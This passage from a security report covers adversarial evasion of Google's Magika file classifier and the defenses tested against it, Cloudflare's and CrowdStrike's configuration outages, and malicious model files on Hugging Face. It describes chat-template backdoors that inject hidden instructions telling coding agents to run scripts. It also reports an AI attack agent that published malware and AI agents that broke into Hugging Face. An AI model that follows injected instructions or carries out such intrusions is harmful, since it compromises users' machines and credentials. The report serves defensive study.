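Magika scored lower in a later outside test. Nandan, Brautbar and Raff (2026), in *Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification*, ran Magika 1.0.1 on source code and other text files and measured an average F1 of 91%, with 63% for HTML, 49% for ASP web pages and 31% for plain text. The researchers work for CrowdStrike, a security company, and use the paper to promote their own model, which scored 98%. They trained it on files from the same collection as the test, which gives it an advantage. They also acknowledge that many of the plain-text files contained bits of code,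 so some of Magika's errors there are debatable. Still, a buyer who mainly needs to tell text formats apart should not assume 99%.

### What Gmail gained

Google's *Magika* (2024), the post that announced the release, reports that in Google's own services Magika improved identification accuracy by 50% over the earlier handwritten rules, allowed Google to send 11% more files to specialized scanners for malicious documents, and reduced the share of unidentified files to 3%.

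Nasr and colleagues attribute a different figure to Google, an F1 score 12% higher than that of "previous rule-based systems". The Magika paper also reports a 12% gain, but over the best public tool rather than Google's earlier rules. The announcement doesn't define the accuracy that rose by 50%. If accuracy means the share of files identified correctly, the old rules got at most two-thirds right, since a 50% rise from two-thirds reaches 100%. Google may have meant something else, such as a 50% drop in errors.

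The 11% figure is more informative because it describes what happened to the files. The Magika paper also estimates that Gmail now scans several million more files a day for Microsoft Office malware than it would have with the older methods. The remaining 3% is still a lot of mail. Google processes hundreds of billions of files a week, and 3% of each hundred billion is three billion.

None of these figures measures how much more malware Gmail caught as a result. Most of the additional files were presumably harmless, and other scanners would have stopped some of the harmful ones anyway. Google has good evidence that Magika improved routing, but weaker public evidence of how much safer this made its users.

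### The 2025 attack study

The Magika paper warned that attackers might fool the network with small changes to a file, and that open weights could help them. Nasr and colleagues tested this. They all did the work at Google or Google DeepMind, and several had helped build Magika.

Rule-based tools have the same general weakness. According to the Magika paper, one extra space can make such a tool misidentify a file. Magika was unusual because Gmail ran the same weights that anyone could download. An attacker could therefore develop and test an altered file on their own computer, without sending Gmail any messages that might reveal the attempt.

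The researchers used 1,130 files, ten of each of the 113 types. They first measured how easily they could mislead the network without requiring the altered files to still work. Changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of the files.

They then required the files to keep working, and tested seven common formats, including PDF, Word, Excel and JavaScript. Changing 13 bytes made Magika misidentify 90% of the files, and with no limit on changes it misidentified all of them. At ten files per format, the test would have covered only about 70 files, so the 90% figure is less precise than the size of the full collection suggests. But the vulnerability itself is hard to doubt, because Magika failed on every format.

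Thirteen bytes is less than 1% of what Magika reads, and a far smaller part of most files. But the researchers caution against using this number to measure how hard an attack is. A person might notice changes to half of a photograph, but nobody reads the raw bytes of a program, and an attacker who needs to change a thousand of them can often do so. The count is mainly useful for comparing defenses.

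The team also ran one complete test, with advance permission from Gmail. They altered a malicious PDF so that Magika no longer recognized it as a PDF and sent it to a second account of their own, and Gmail delivered it.

The test shows that the attack was possible, but not how often it would have worked. The researchers chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners had missed, so Gmail's signature check would be unlikely to stop it. Gmail also considers a file's extension and blocks some extensions outright, so the file had to get past those checks and conventional type-detection tools as well as Magika. The changes this required could make the attachment harder for a recipient to open. The team confirmed that it opened on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, but other systems choose programs for files in different ways.

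Those conditions also matter in judging whether Magika left Gmail worse off than before. Gmail had added Magika alongside its older type checks, and the attackers still had to defeat both. A file that fooled only Magika might have gone to the right scanner anyway. If so, the attack mostly returned Gmail to roughly the level of protection it had before Magika. Gmail would be worse off if a wrong answer from Magika could override a correct one from an older tool, or if Google had relaxed its old rules after adding the model. The test doesn't show whether either happened, because the file evaded all the checks at once.

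Nasr and colleagues say that Gmail had come to rely on Magika for the file types it identified best. For those types, the network was part of the trusted computing base, although its developers had never claimed it could withstand a deliberate attack.

Real attackers have seldom used methods like these. The researchers explain that attackers can usually find an easier way to defeat a system than calculating small changes to its input. They argue that here, misleading the router was easier than writing malware that could fool a specialized scanner.

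### Giving Gmail a private model

Gmail could replace the public weights with a private model. The researchers tried several ways of making one, assuming an attacker would know how Google built it but not have its weights or any secret settings. Such an attacker can train substitute models on similar data, alter a file until it fools them, and hope it fools the private model too.

When the same network was retrained from a different random starting point, an attacker with one substitute succeeded 35% of the time by changing ten bytes, compared with at least 90% for an attacker with the actual weights. The success rate approached that of a direct attack as the attacker trained more substitutes. Changing the network's design or secretly changing which parts of the file it reads also increased the computation needed for an attack. But an attacker who trained thousands of substitutes still succeeded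 more than 90% of the time against a network that secretly read different parts of the file.

The researchers also tried adversarial training, the most successful general defense in earlier research. Developers alter files during training and teach the model to identify them correctly. The model then resists changes up to the size it was trained on, but larger changes cause it to misidentify files almost every time.

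Adversarial training also made the model less accurate on unaltered files. Accuracy fell from 99% to 97% when the researchers trained the model to resist ten changed bytes, and to below 90% at fifteen. The drop to 97% triples the number of errors, and at Gmail's scale each percentage point lost means another billion errors for every hundred billion files processed. All users would face these errors every day, while the training would help only during an attack of this kind. The team did not pursue the method further.

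The defense they chose scrambles the input with a secret key. It uses part of AES, a standard encryption method that repeats the same steps for ten or more rounds. Full encryption would make the bytes look random and leave the model with nothing to learn, so the team applied only one round to each 16-byte block and trained the private model on the result. Enough of the original pattern survived for the model to remain accurate, but accuracy dropped sharply with more rounds. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) had proposed a related defense for programs that classify images.

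To test the new defense, the researchers trained 512 substitute models with different keys and looked for file changes that fooled all of them together. The resulting files, with 50 bytes changed, fooled the private model only 20% of the time. The researchers suspect that some of those successes were ordinary model errors that had little to do with the attack. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, compared with the few milliseconds Magika already takes. Google has put the defense into Gmail.

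The improvement from 90% at 13 bytes to 20% at 50 bytes reflects a change in the attacker's access as well as in the model. The attacker had Gmail's actual weights in the earlier test but only substitute models in the later one. Someone who obtained the private weights and the key could still defeat the new model. Enough random changes can also cause errors, and the researchers found that an attacker who can repeatedly test files against the private model does better than one who relies on substitutes. Anyone can open a Gmail account and send files to it, so Google also has to detect and limit repeated testing.

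Google now has to train and maintain the private model separately from the public one, and keep both its weights and its key secret. Replacing a leaked key would require retraining, since the model was trained on bytes scrambled with that key. For comparison, the first version of Magika took almost a week to train on one graphics card.

### Public weights and secret weights

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that releasing Magika openly may have made it easier to attack, but they defend the release because it lets security researchers study a real system and develop better protection. They took a similar approach with their own work, publishing the defense code and withholding the attack code, which universities can request.

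The researchers' own study only weakly supports the argument, because they worked at Google, had Gmail's cooperation and received the test files from Magika's developers. They could probably have done the same study on a model that Google had never released.

The independent tests are better evidence. Cannings and the CrowdStrike team could run Magika on their own files without permission, and they found weaknesses that the developers' test had not shown. By the time of the Magika paper, people outside Google had submitted more than a hundred bug reports and proposed changes. SnortML's customers, by contrast, had no public figures on evasion.

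But publishing a model brings most of these benefits even if the publisher protects its own service with a different one. Google could have released Magika in 2024 and run a separately trained version in Gmail from the start. The results suggest that without the keyed scrambling, this would have slowed attackers only a little, because they could build good substitutes from the public design and training method. With the scrambling, Google can keep the public model and remove most of the advantage it gives attackers, but outsiders can no longer check the accuracy of the version in Gmail.

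Other users of Magika don't get this protection automatically. The public model had over a million downloads a month by November 2025, and both VirusTotal and the malware-tracking site abuse.ch have adopted it. An organization that routes files with the public weights is in the position Gmail was in before the study, although Nasr and colleagues attacked the first version and later models may respond differently. To copy Gmail's defense, the organization would have to train its own model with its own key. Google has not released its training data, so the organization would also need to collect millions of files.

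Copies of the model can also be hard to replace. *magika-go* (2026), an unofficial version for the Go programming language, builds the model into the finished program. This removes the risk of a missing or altered weights file, but a developer who wants a newer model has to rebuild the program and send it to every user. The project page for Google's *Magika* describes it as "not an official Google project" and disclaims any warranty, so a company that builds a mail filter around the public version has no promise of support if the model fails.

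## The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Copies of Magika built into other programs can be slow to update. Cloudflare, which relays and filters traffic for millions of websites, instead built a new data file for its bot-detection model every five minutes and sent it to its entire network. On November 18, 2025, some of those files were too large for the software that read them, and many sites that relied on Cloudflare showed error pages for much of the next three hours.

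### How Cloudflare scores requests

A request to a site that uses Cloudflare first reaches one of Cloudflare's servers. There, a program called the core proxy applies the site's security settings, then passes the request on or answers it from a stored copy. The proxy's Bot Management module runs a learned classifier that estimates whether a person or a program sent the request and gives it a score. Scores run from 1 (almost certainly automated) to 99 (almost certainly human), according to Cloudflare's *Bot scores*. Customers write rules that use the score, such as blocking any request below 30.

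The classifier bases its score on features such as a request's headers or signals from the browser. According to Cloudflare (2025), a "feature file" lists the features for the model, and the company refreshes it every few minutes to keep up with new kinds of bots. The weights changed much more slowly, with new versions of the model coming out months or years apart. Cloudflare made version 9 the default in May 2025.

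### How the file outgrew its limit

Cloudflare built the feature file by querying a database for the names of all the columns in a table of request features. The database spreads its data over many machines, but users normally saw only one combined table, not the underlying tables on each machine. The query didn't specify which of these tables to include, and this hadn't mattered because its results had covered only the combined one.

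At 11:05 UTC, engineers began giving users explicit permission to see the underlying tables as well. They wanted queries to run under individual accounts so that one user's bad query would be less likely to affect others. The query that built the feature file now found the same columns more than once and wrote the duplicates into the file.

The model used about 60 features. To save time, the bot module reserved memory in advance for up to 200, and the new file exceeded that limit. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, which would give only about 120 features. In a more technical passage of the same post, it says the rows "more than" doubled, but they must have more than tripled to exceed the limit. The cause isn't in doubt, though, because restoring an older file fixed the problem.

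The newer version of the proxy checked the limit correctly, but its programmers had used a shortcut that stops the program if a step returns an error. When the check returned an error, the proxy crashed and the visitor got an error page. They had written the proxy in Rust, which doesn't prevent this kind of crash. Crashing is safer than corrupting memory, but it still causes an outage if the program carries everyone's traffic.

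No attacker was involved. The database returned accurate results, and Cloudflare reported no fault in the model's weights. The company's own system built the file, so a digital signature would only have confirmed that the file was genuine.

### Three hours to find one file

The first errors reached customers at 11:28, and an automated test detected them three minutes later. The permission change was still spreading through the database, so each new feature file could be good or bad depending on which machines ran the query. The whole network therefore failed, recovered and failed again. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by Cisco's internet-monitoring business ThousandEyes, describes how a test of one service might succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45.

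The failures came and went, which internal faults rarely do, so Cloudflare's engineers suspected that an attack was flooding the network with traffic. By coincidence, the company's status page also went down, although it was hosted on another company's systems. The engineers had changed the database gradually as a precaution, but the files it produced went everywhere at once, and the mixture of old and new settings made the fault harder to recognize.

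By 13:37 the team was confident that the feature file had caused the outage. At 14:24 it stopped the system from making new feature files, and by 14:30 a good file had restored most core traffic. The remaining services recovered by 17:06. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the repair plan it published a month later, gives the outage's length as about two hours and ten minutes, but the original timeline shows just over three hours between the first errors and the main recovery.

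Cloudflare's dependence on its own products made the repair harder. Its security systems blocked some staff from the tools they needed. Turnstile, its test for telling people from bots, also failed. The dashboard login required Turnstile, so customers could not log in to change their settings.

Some customers changed their DNS records, the public directory entries that tell browsers where to find a site, so that visitors bypassed Cloudflare. Their sites came back, but without Cloudflare's bot filtering or the copies it stores close to visitors. When the social network X did this, ThousandEyes measured network delay in Tokyo rising from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds. Some organizations kept bypassing Cloudflare for a day or longer.

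### Errors on one proxy, zeros on the other

Cloudflare was moving customers from an older proxy to the newer one, and both received the oversized file. The newer proxy failed closed, returning errors for traffic that needed the bot module, whether it came from people or bots. The older proxy kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero.

Zero isn't on the scale from 1 to 99. In Cloudflare's documentation it means that Bot Management did not evaluate the request. But it is still a number, and a rule that blocks low numbers will block it. Cloudflare's *Challenge bad bots*, a guide for customers, suggests several rules that would treat a zero differently:

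| Customer's rule | Effect on a request with a score of 0 |
|---|---|
| Block if the score is exactly 1 | Lets it through |
| Challenge if the score is from 2 to 29 | Lets it through |
| Block if the score is below 30, unless it is a known good bot | Blocks it, unless it is a known good bot |

The guide is from 2026, so it doesn't show which rules customers had in November 2025. Cloudflare did report that customers who blocked bots would have seen large numbers of false positives, meaning that their sites failed closed and turned away real people. The same wrong output would have made a site with either of the first two rules fail open, because the rule would have stopped no bots.

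Wrong scores are also harder to notice than errors. An operator can see error pages, but a score of zero looks like a valid result, much as a misrouted attachment in Gmail could look clean. A safer design would return a non-numeric value when there is no score, so that customers had to decide in advance how to handle it.

The proxy could have rejected the new file and kept the previous one, which was only minutes old. Cloudflare now calls this "fail stale", and for this fault it was a better option than failing open or closed. The model would have missed a few hours of adjustments, which would have mattered little because its weights were typically months old.

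If no usable file remains, Cloudflare prefers to let traffic through unscored because it considers reduced protection better than downtime. That is reasonable for most web pages, but a bank might prefer downtime to a less protected login page. An attacker who found a way to trigger the error could also switch the filter off at will. Cloudflare (2025) says some services will probably let customers choose whether to let unscored traffic through or block it.

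### Speed against testing

Cloudflare already released software in stages. New versions went first to employees' traffic, then to free customers, then to growing shares of the rest, and the system automatically reversed a release if errors rose. Configuration changes, including the feature file, skipped both the stages and the automatic reversal. The system that distributed them could reach 90% of servers within seconds.

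Cloudflare updated the feature file quickly because people who run bots change their methods as soon as a filter catches them, and a filter that takes a week to update would be a week behind those changes. A full staged release for every file would also be difficult. At one file every five minutes, Cloudflare would produce about 2,000 a week, and if each spent half an hour in testing, six newer files would be waiting by the time it finished.

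However, the bad file in November crashed the proxy as soon as the proxy loaded it, so trying it on a single test server or counting its rows would have exposed the problem in seconds. Longer trials are for subtler faults, such as a feature that makes the model slightly worse at judging one type of browser. Cloudflare could have caught this file and still distributed updates nearly as fast. In its repair plan, the company conceded that near-instant changes were useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

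### What Cloudflare promised and what it finished

On the day of the outage, Cloudflare promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks input from users. It also promised more global "kill switches" for turning features off, a review of how each proxy module handles errors, and limits on the computing power error reports could use.

Less than three weeks later, a kill switch caused another outage. On December 5, Cloudflare was increasing how much of each request its firewall examines, to protect customers from a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Engineers released that change gradually, but an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so they used a kill switch to turn the tool off through the system that updates every server within seconds. Nobody had used the kill switch on that type of rule before, and it triggered a bug that had been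 in the older proxy for years. About 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic failed for 25 minutes. This time the newer proxy was unaffected.

Cloudflare then planned to stage its configuration changes and improve error handling by the end of March 2026. While that work was under way, on February 20, a configuration change caused a smaller outage by withdrawing about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses from Cloudflare's network (Cloudflare, 2026). Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) points out that the change was part of an effort to improve reliability by automating a task that customers had requested.

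In May 2026, Cloudflare reported that it had completed the work that would have prevented the November and December outages. A new system called Snapstone packages configuration changes, releases them in stages, monitors for errors and reverses bad changes. Proxy modules fall back on the last good configuration when possible. Cloudflare says that if the November fault happened again, it would affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it.

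That is Cloudflare's own assessment, and the company says it stages internal configuration changes "in most cases", so some may still go everywhere at once. But the design addresses the fault at two points, because the proxy should now refuse to load a bad file even if the file passed through every stage.

### The same failure without a model

Cloudflare later described the cause of the November outage as a failed rollout of its machine-learning classifier. A larger outage sixteen months earlier suggests that machine learning was only part of the cause.

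CrowdStrike sells software that monitors computers for signs of intrusion. On July 19, 2024, it sent out new detection content that crashed Windows machines around the world. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* puts the number at more than eight million. The update was available for 78 minutes.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a definition file that specified 21 inputs for a type of detection rule, while the program supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never read it. One of the new rules required a particular value, so the program tried to read an input that didn't exist. Part of the software runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, so the error crashed the whole machine. Ten days later, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were online again.

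The faulty rules were handwritten heuristics, which CrowdStrike describes as "separate and distinct" from its AI. The learned models came with full software releases, a slower and safer route that included much more testing.

| | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Cloudflare, November 2025 | Cloudflare, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Detection rules | List of inputs to a bot model | Switch for a rule-testing tool |
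| What the software got wrong | Read a 21st input when it had 20 | Crashed on a file with more than 200 features | Looked for a result that a disabled rule hadn't produced |
| Did a learned model use the changed data? | No | Yes | No |
| Did the company stage the change? | No | No | No |
| Main effect | More than eight million machines crashed | Most core traffic disrupted for about three hours | 28% of web traffic failed for 25 minutes |

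CrowdStrike's program did not check the number of inputs, while Cloudflare's did but crashed when the check failed. A limit helps only if the program can respond sensibly when a file exceeds it. CrowdStrike has since added the missing check, begun releasing detection content in stages and given customers more control over when they receive it.

CrowdStrike's tests also show why validation can't replace a staged rollout. Its validator relied on the same incorrect definition as the rule writers, and its test rules accepted anything in the 21st position. A trial on a small group of real machines would have revealed the crash even if no one had thought to test for it.

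### What the model added

Any security product that sends frequent updates to a program in a critical position can fail in these ways, with or without machine learning. The feature file that broke in November was one more such update, and it existed only because Cloudflare used a classifier. Customers on the older proxy who didn't use bot scores were unaffected. The misleading score of zero also came from the scoring system, although a handwritten scoring formula could have had the same defect.

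Learned classifiers do create another risk that a file-size check can't catch, because new weights can load without error and still score many people as bots. This risk is a greater concern now that Cloudflare has started changing its weights much more often. Pope's *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence* announced in August 2026 that the company would retrain the bot model continuously on live traffic.

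Each new version first runs in "shadow mode", where it scores real requests without affecting any visitors. Cloudflare compares its scores with the current version's and checks evidence such as how often visitors solve the challenges they receive. It doesn't release a version that would treat real people worse. Pope also describes a gradual rollout that engineers can pause or reverse. Even a good update can move some visitors across a customer's threshold, so Cloudflare advises customers to recheck their bot-score rules from time to time.

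## Malicious model files on Hugging Face

Cloudflare itself made the file that crashed its proxy. A team that downloads a model from the internet takes a different risk, because a stranger made the file and may have hidden code in it. Most such downloads come from Hugging Face, the largest model hub, where anyone can upload a model. *PickleFuzzer* (2026), a study of programs that read pickle files, reports that Hugging Face hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026. Pickle is a Python storage format that can run code when a file is loaded.

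### How loading a pickle can run code

According to the official documentation for Python's *pickle* module, pickling turns objects in a program's memory into a stream of bytes, and unpickling turns the bytes back into objects. The object might be a trained model, with its weights, settings and the structure that connects them.

A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding objects, not just a description of them. A comment in Android's copy of the Python source code calls a pickle "a program for a virtual pickle machine". The machine is a small interpreter inside Python. It carries out each instruction once, in order, and keeps its unfinished work in a stack, where each new item goes on top. When it reaches the stop instruction, the top item is the finished object.

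Most pickle instructions are harmless steps, such as putting a number on the stack or adding an item to a list. But some import a Python function by name, and others call that function with whatever inputs the file supplies. Legitimate model files need both kinds. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of pickle security, gives the example of a library that stores a model's weights in a separate file, so the pickle has to call the library's own function to read them when someone loads the model.

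The format does not limit these calls to functions that a model needs. The documentation warns that, by default, Python will import "any class or function that it finds in the pickle data". A pickle contains only the function's name, not its code, but Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* guide points out that Python already comes with functions that will run any text as a program. A malicious pickle can call one of these and do anything that the person loading it could do.

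All this happens before the model scores any input. The rest of the file may contain a working model, so the user may not notice anything wrong.

An ordinary patch can't fix this, because pickle is working as designed. The documentation tells readers to unpickle only data they trust, and Kellas and colleagues trace public warnings about the danger to 2011.

### Why developers used it anyway

Pickle is convenient because it can save nearly any Python object without extra code, whereas JSON, a common text format, can by default store only some of Python's basic types. Python's developers also promise that later versions will still read old pickle files.

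Python is the main language for machine learning, and PyTorch, the most widely used framework for building models, adopted Python's pickle format as its default for saving weights. The danger hardly matters when researchers reload their own files, since nobody else has touched them, but it does matter when they upload those files and thousands of strangers load them. ReversingLabs, a security company, points out that advice to load pickles only from trusted sources conflicts with the idea of an open site for sharing models.

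Hugging Face released Safetensors, a safer format than pickle, in September 2022. In its pickle guide, written while Safetensors was still experimental, the company correctly predicted that pickle "isn't going anywhere soon". Converting a model can cause compatibility problems, and developers who convert one often leave the old pickle beside the new file so that existing programs keep working. ReversingLabs reports that Hugging Face considered banning pickles or doing nothing, but chose to allow them and try to make them safer.

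### How common pickles are

Kellas and colleagues measured pickle use on Hugging Face ten times over about two years, counting only repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. (A repository is a project's folder on the site and can hold several versions of a model.) In the last measurement, in March 2025, 44.9% of these popular repositories contained pickle files. Together, those repositories were downloaded more than 2.1 billion times a month.

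The second figure counts downloads of repositories that contain a pickle, but many users of those repositories never load one. About 1.7 billion of the downloads went to repositories that also offered Safetensors. Repositories with only pickles, where users had no safer file to choose, accounted for a little over 400 million downloads, about a fifth of the total. This group included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models.

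*PickleFuzzer* highlights that monthly downloads of repositories with pickles quadrupled over the same survey, from 500 million to 2.1 billion. Most of the increase probably reflects the growth of Hugging Face as a whole, since the number of repositories popular enough to be included rose more than sevenfold, from 2,296 to 16,661.

A newer study, *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), found a much lower share, with pickles in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 repositories that had more than 1,000 monthly downloads. But it included only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, whereas the earlier survey included popular repositories of any age. The earlier figure may also be somewhat too high, because Kellas and colleagues judged the format from file extensions. When Qin and colleagues tested 1,266 files whose extensions suggested pickle but which had no scan result from Hugging Face, 580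 turned out not to need pickle.

The difference is still large enough to suggest that developers now choose pickle much less often for new models. However, users still download the old pickle models, and some new ones are very popular, including one from OpenAI that was drawing 7.2 million downloads a month. Nobody can say how far the share for all popular repositories has fallen without repeating the 2025 survey.

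### What researchers have found inside them

Nearly all of these pickles are harmless. The early finds of harmful ones came mostly from security companies, and many were demonstrations.

In early 2024, JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reported about 100 malicious models, most of them in PyTorch's format. JFrog, which sells software security tools, said it had counted only models with "real, harmful payloads". But it also said in the post that most of the malicious code came from researchers and bug hunters who wanted to show that they could run code. One model, for example, only opened the calculator on a Mac.

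Another file was more worrying because loading it would have opened a connection to a distant server, giving whoever ran the server control of the computer. The server's address belonged to a South Korean research network. A later copy of the file used a different address and carried a notice telling people not to download it. JFrog suspected that researchers were responsible, but said researchers shouldn't publish working attack code that connects to a real machine. To learn more, JFrog let a decoy computer full of fake secrets connect to the attacker's server. The connection lasted a day, and no commands arrived.

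In February 2025, ReversingLabs described two more models that gave a remote server control of the computer. Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged either one. The pickles were damaged, but the malicious code came first and ran before Python reached the damaged part and raised an error. The attacker had also compressed the files in a way that PyTorch's normal loading function couldn't open, so a victim would have had to take extra steps to load them. ReversingLabs thought the models looked like a test of a new method. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’* quoted that assessment, though its headline suggested something worse.

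A larger scan gives a rough idea of how rare malicious models are. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, ran 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between March 25 and May 5, 2026, and watched what each one did. They found 41 malicious models, all from Hugging Face, or about 1 in 2,600 of the 105,000 they ran from that site. They classed only two as real-world malware. One gave an attacker remote control and stayed on the site for three days before anyone detected it. The other collected information about the computer and sent it out.

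Other scans found different rates. Ali and Case cite an earlier project, MalHug, that found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, or about 1 in 7,700. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a JFrog count of 400 among more than a million. These scans used different methods and covered different periods, so they can't establish a trend. Kellas and colleagues cite a study in which the rate of malicious model uploads rose fivefold in one year. But that rise could reflect more uploads by bug hunters rather than more crime, and Ali and Case's results suggest that real malware is a small part of the total.

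Their method flags a model only if the model does something harmful while under observation. This avoids false alarms over suspicious but harmless code, though it could miss a model that waits for a particular date or machine before acting.

### Attacks that don't need a pickle

Almost all the malicious models that Kellas and colleagues knew of in 2025 used pickle, but other formats can also carry code. Keras, a framework closely tied to TensorFlow, lets developers put their own code in a layer of a neural network. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) concludes that any format that mixes data with executable logic has this problem. Three cases from 2026 show that attackers have started to use the other parts of a download.

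The simplest method is to get the user to run a malicious script. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a fake copy of Privacy Filter, OpenAI's model for protecting personal information. The copy appeared on Hugging Face under a similar name, with OpenAI's description copied almost word for word. The fake page added one instruction, to start the model by running a script from the repository. The script appeared to load a model and then, on Windows, downloaded a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The format of the weights made no difference, because the user ran the attacker's program directly.

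According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), JFrog reported on November 24, 2026, that an AI agent designed for attacking computer systems had published a fake version of Llama, Meta's open language model. The repository contained code that steals passwords and access keys from servers that run models. JFrog could tell that an agent had built it because the agent tested the code on its own machine fourteen seconds after the upload and accidentally published its own access key and database password. The person directing the agent has not been identified.

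The fake Llama included two malicious pickles but didn't need them to run malicious code. Some models on Hugging Face come with their own Python code because they use a design that the standard library doesn't support. The library runs that code only if the user turns on an option to trust it. With the option on, the attacker's code would have run before the library read any weights, so replacing the pickles with Safetensors files would not have helped. Five hours later, the agent uploaded a second model that contained no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for it because there was no pickle to scan.

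The third case involved chat templates, the small programs that control how a runtime combines the user's message, any earlier replies and any standing instructions into the single text that a language model reads. GGUF, the format that llama.cpp uses, stores the template in the same file as the weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) explains that the runtime loads the template automatically, and that anyone who republishes a model can change its template without retraining it.

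Runtimes such as llama.cpp run the template in a restricted environment, where it can't run commands on the computer. It can still add text to a conversation without the user seeing it. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) found two groups of models that took advantage of this. In one group, a certain phrase from the user made the template insert a fake instruction for a coding agent to download and run a script. The attack would work only if the agent had permission to run commands and followed the instruction.

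The other group consisted of two models, each with a Windows program for remote control hidden after the weights. The runtime reads only the parts of a GGUF file that the file's index points to, so it ignored the program and the models worked normally. On November 26 the attacker changed both chat templates so that the models would begin each answer with a request to run a command, which would have extracted the hidden program and started it. Loading either model was therefore harmless unless the user ran the command. The loader for Safetensors rejects files with extra data at the end, but models in that format can also have chat templates, in a separate file.

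Düzgün found these models in a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, published on November 27. The scan found five malicious models, but this count is not comparable to the 41 that Ali and Case found among 105,000, because the two scans looked for different things. Düzgün's tool checks GGUF files for suspicious templates and hidden data without running anything. It was not built to find a malicious pickle, a script like the one in the fake Privacy Filter, or weights that someone had trained to misbehave. Repositories without a GGUF file could hardly have added to the count.

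Chat templates matter only for language models, so small classifiers like SnortML and Magika don't need them. Scripts and accompanying Python code can come with a model of any kind.

### Downloads and victims

| Case | Downloads | What happened to the files | Evidence of victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog, early 2024 | Not given | One deleted, another blocked after users complained | Complaints from users of one model |
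| ReversingLabs, February 2025 | Not given | Removed within 24 hours of the report | None reported |
| HiddenLayer, May 2026 | About 244,000, mostly fake | Removed after the report | None named |
| JFrog, November 24, 2026 | Not given | All 13 repositories disabled the same day | None; the attacker's stores of stolen data were empty |
| Düzgün, November 27, 2026 | 2,428 | Still online when the report appeared | Unknown |

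A download doesn't show that anyone opened the file, much less that the attack worked. One person may download a model several times, and automated systems, including researchers' own scanners, download models that nobody uses. Attackers can also inflate download counts. The fake Privacy Filter reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours, and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names fitting one of two automatic patterns. HiddenLayer concluded that the popularity was almost certainly fake. It may still have misled visitors, since a model at the top of the list looks safe.

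Düzgün's title refers to "2400+ Victims", but the figure is based on 2,428 downloads, and the report says that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The number of infected computers is probably much smaller, because the hidden program worked only on Windows and the attacker changed the two templates one day before Düzgün counted the downloads. Anyone who had downloaded those models earlier had the malware on disk but no template with instructions to start it.

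Many of the discoverers, including JFrog, ReversingLabs and HiddenLayer, sell products that check models. Both JFrog's 2024 post and ReversingLabs' report end by recommending the company's own product, and Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page describes how JFrog's scanner is built into the site. Düzgün wrote the tool that found the GGUF models, though it is free and open source. These interests are a reason to be wary of counts and headlines, because the companies decide what is malicious and what is a demonstration. There is less reason to doubt the individual cases, since Hugging Face removed or blocked most of the models and the reports describe in detail what the code did.

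Some reports of malware on Hugging Face don't involve models. *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a campaign that used the two sites to advertise password-stealing programs to people looking for game cheats.

### Whether security products are exposed

None of these campaigns is known to have reached a security product. The fake Privacy Filter came closest, because the people who wanted it were trying to protect data, but HiddenLayer mentions no product that included it. The evidence is limited because researchers can examine everything on a public hub but can't see which models a company has copied into its own systems.

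A malicious upload is at most an indirect threat to a vendor that trains its own classifier, as Cisco did for SnortML and Google for Magika. But a security team that downloads a model to sort alerts or filter mail loads a file from someone it may know nothing about, often on a server that holds passwords and has access to sensitive data.

Security teams have reasons to download models. Hugging Face staff used GLM-5.2, an open-weight language model, to study the records of an attack after commercial AI services blocked requests containing real attack code. Running the model on their own machines also kept the attacker's data, including stolen passwords, inside the company. Choosing a well-known model from an established developer avoids most of the cases described here, since nearly all of them came from new or obscure accounts.

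Many vendors are between the two positions. A vendor might start from a public model and train it further on its own malware examples, or its data scientists might try a dozen downloads before building their own model. The finished product could then contain no outside files even though a malicious one had run on a developer's computer. The code that JFrog found in November 2026 searched for passwords and access keys. If it had found one for a vendor's update system, the attacker could have reached every customer without putting a malicious model in the product.

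Downloaders also depend on the security of the hub itself. In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's systems through a malicious dataset. OpenAI later linked the agents to its own models, Fortune (2026) reported. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models.

Pickle adds a risk even for a vendor that loads only its own files. If a product kept its models in a shared database, as Rspamd does, but stored them as pickles, someone who could write to that database could change verdicts and also run commands on every machine that loaded a model.

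## Safe loaders and model scanners: PyTorch and PickleScan

A pickle file can run code when a program loads it, so anyone who uses other people's models needs a way to get the weights without the code. One option is a format with no place for instructions, such as Safetensors. Another is a restricted loader, which reads pickles but lets them call only functions on an allowlist. The last is a scanner, which reads a pickle without running it and looks for functions on a denylist of dangerous ones.

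| Defense | Example | What the file can do when loaded | What happens with a function on neither list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-only format | Safetensors | Supply named arrays of numbers | The file has no way to call one |
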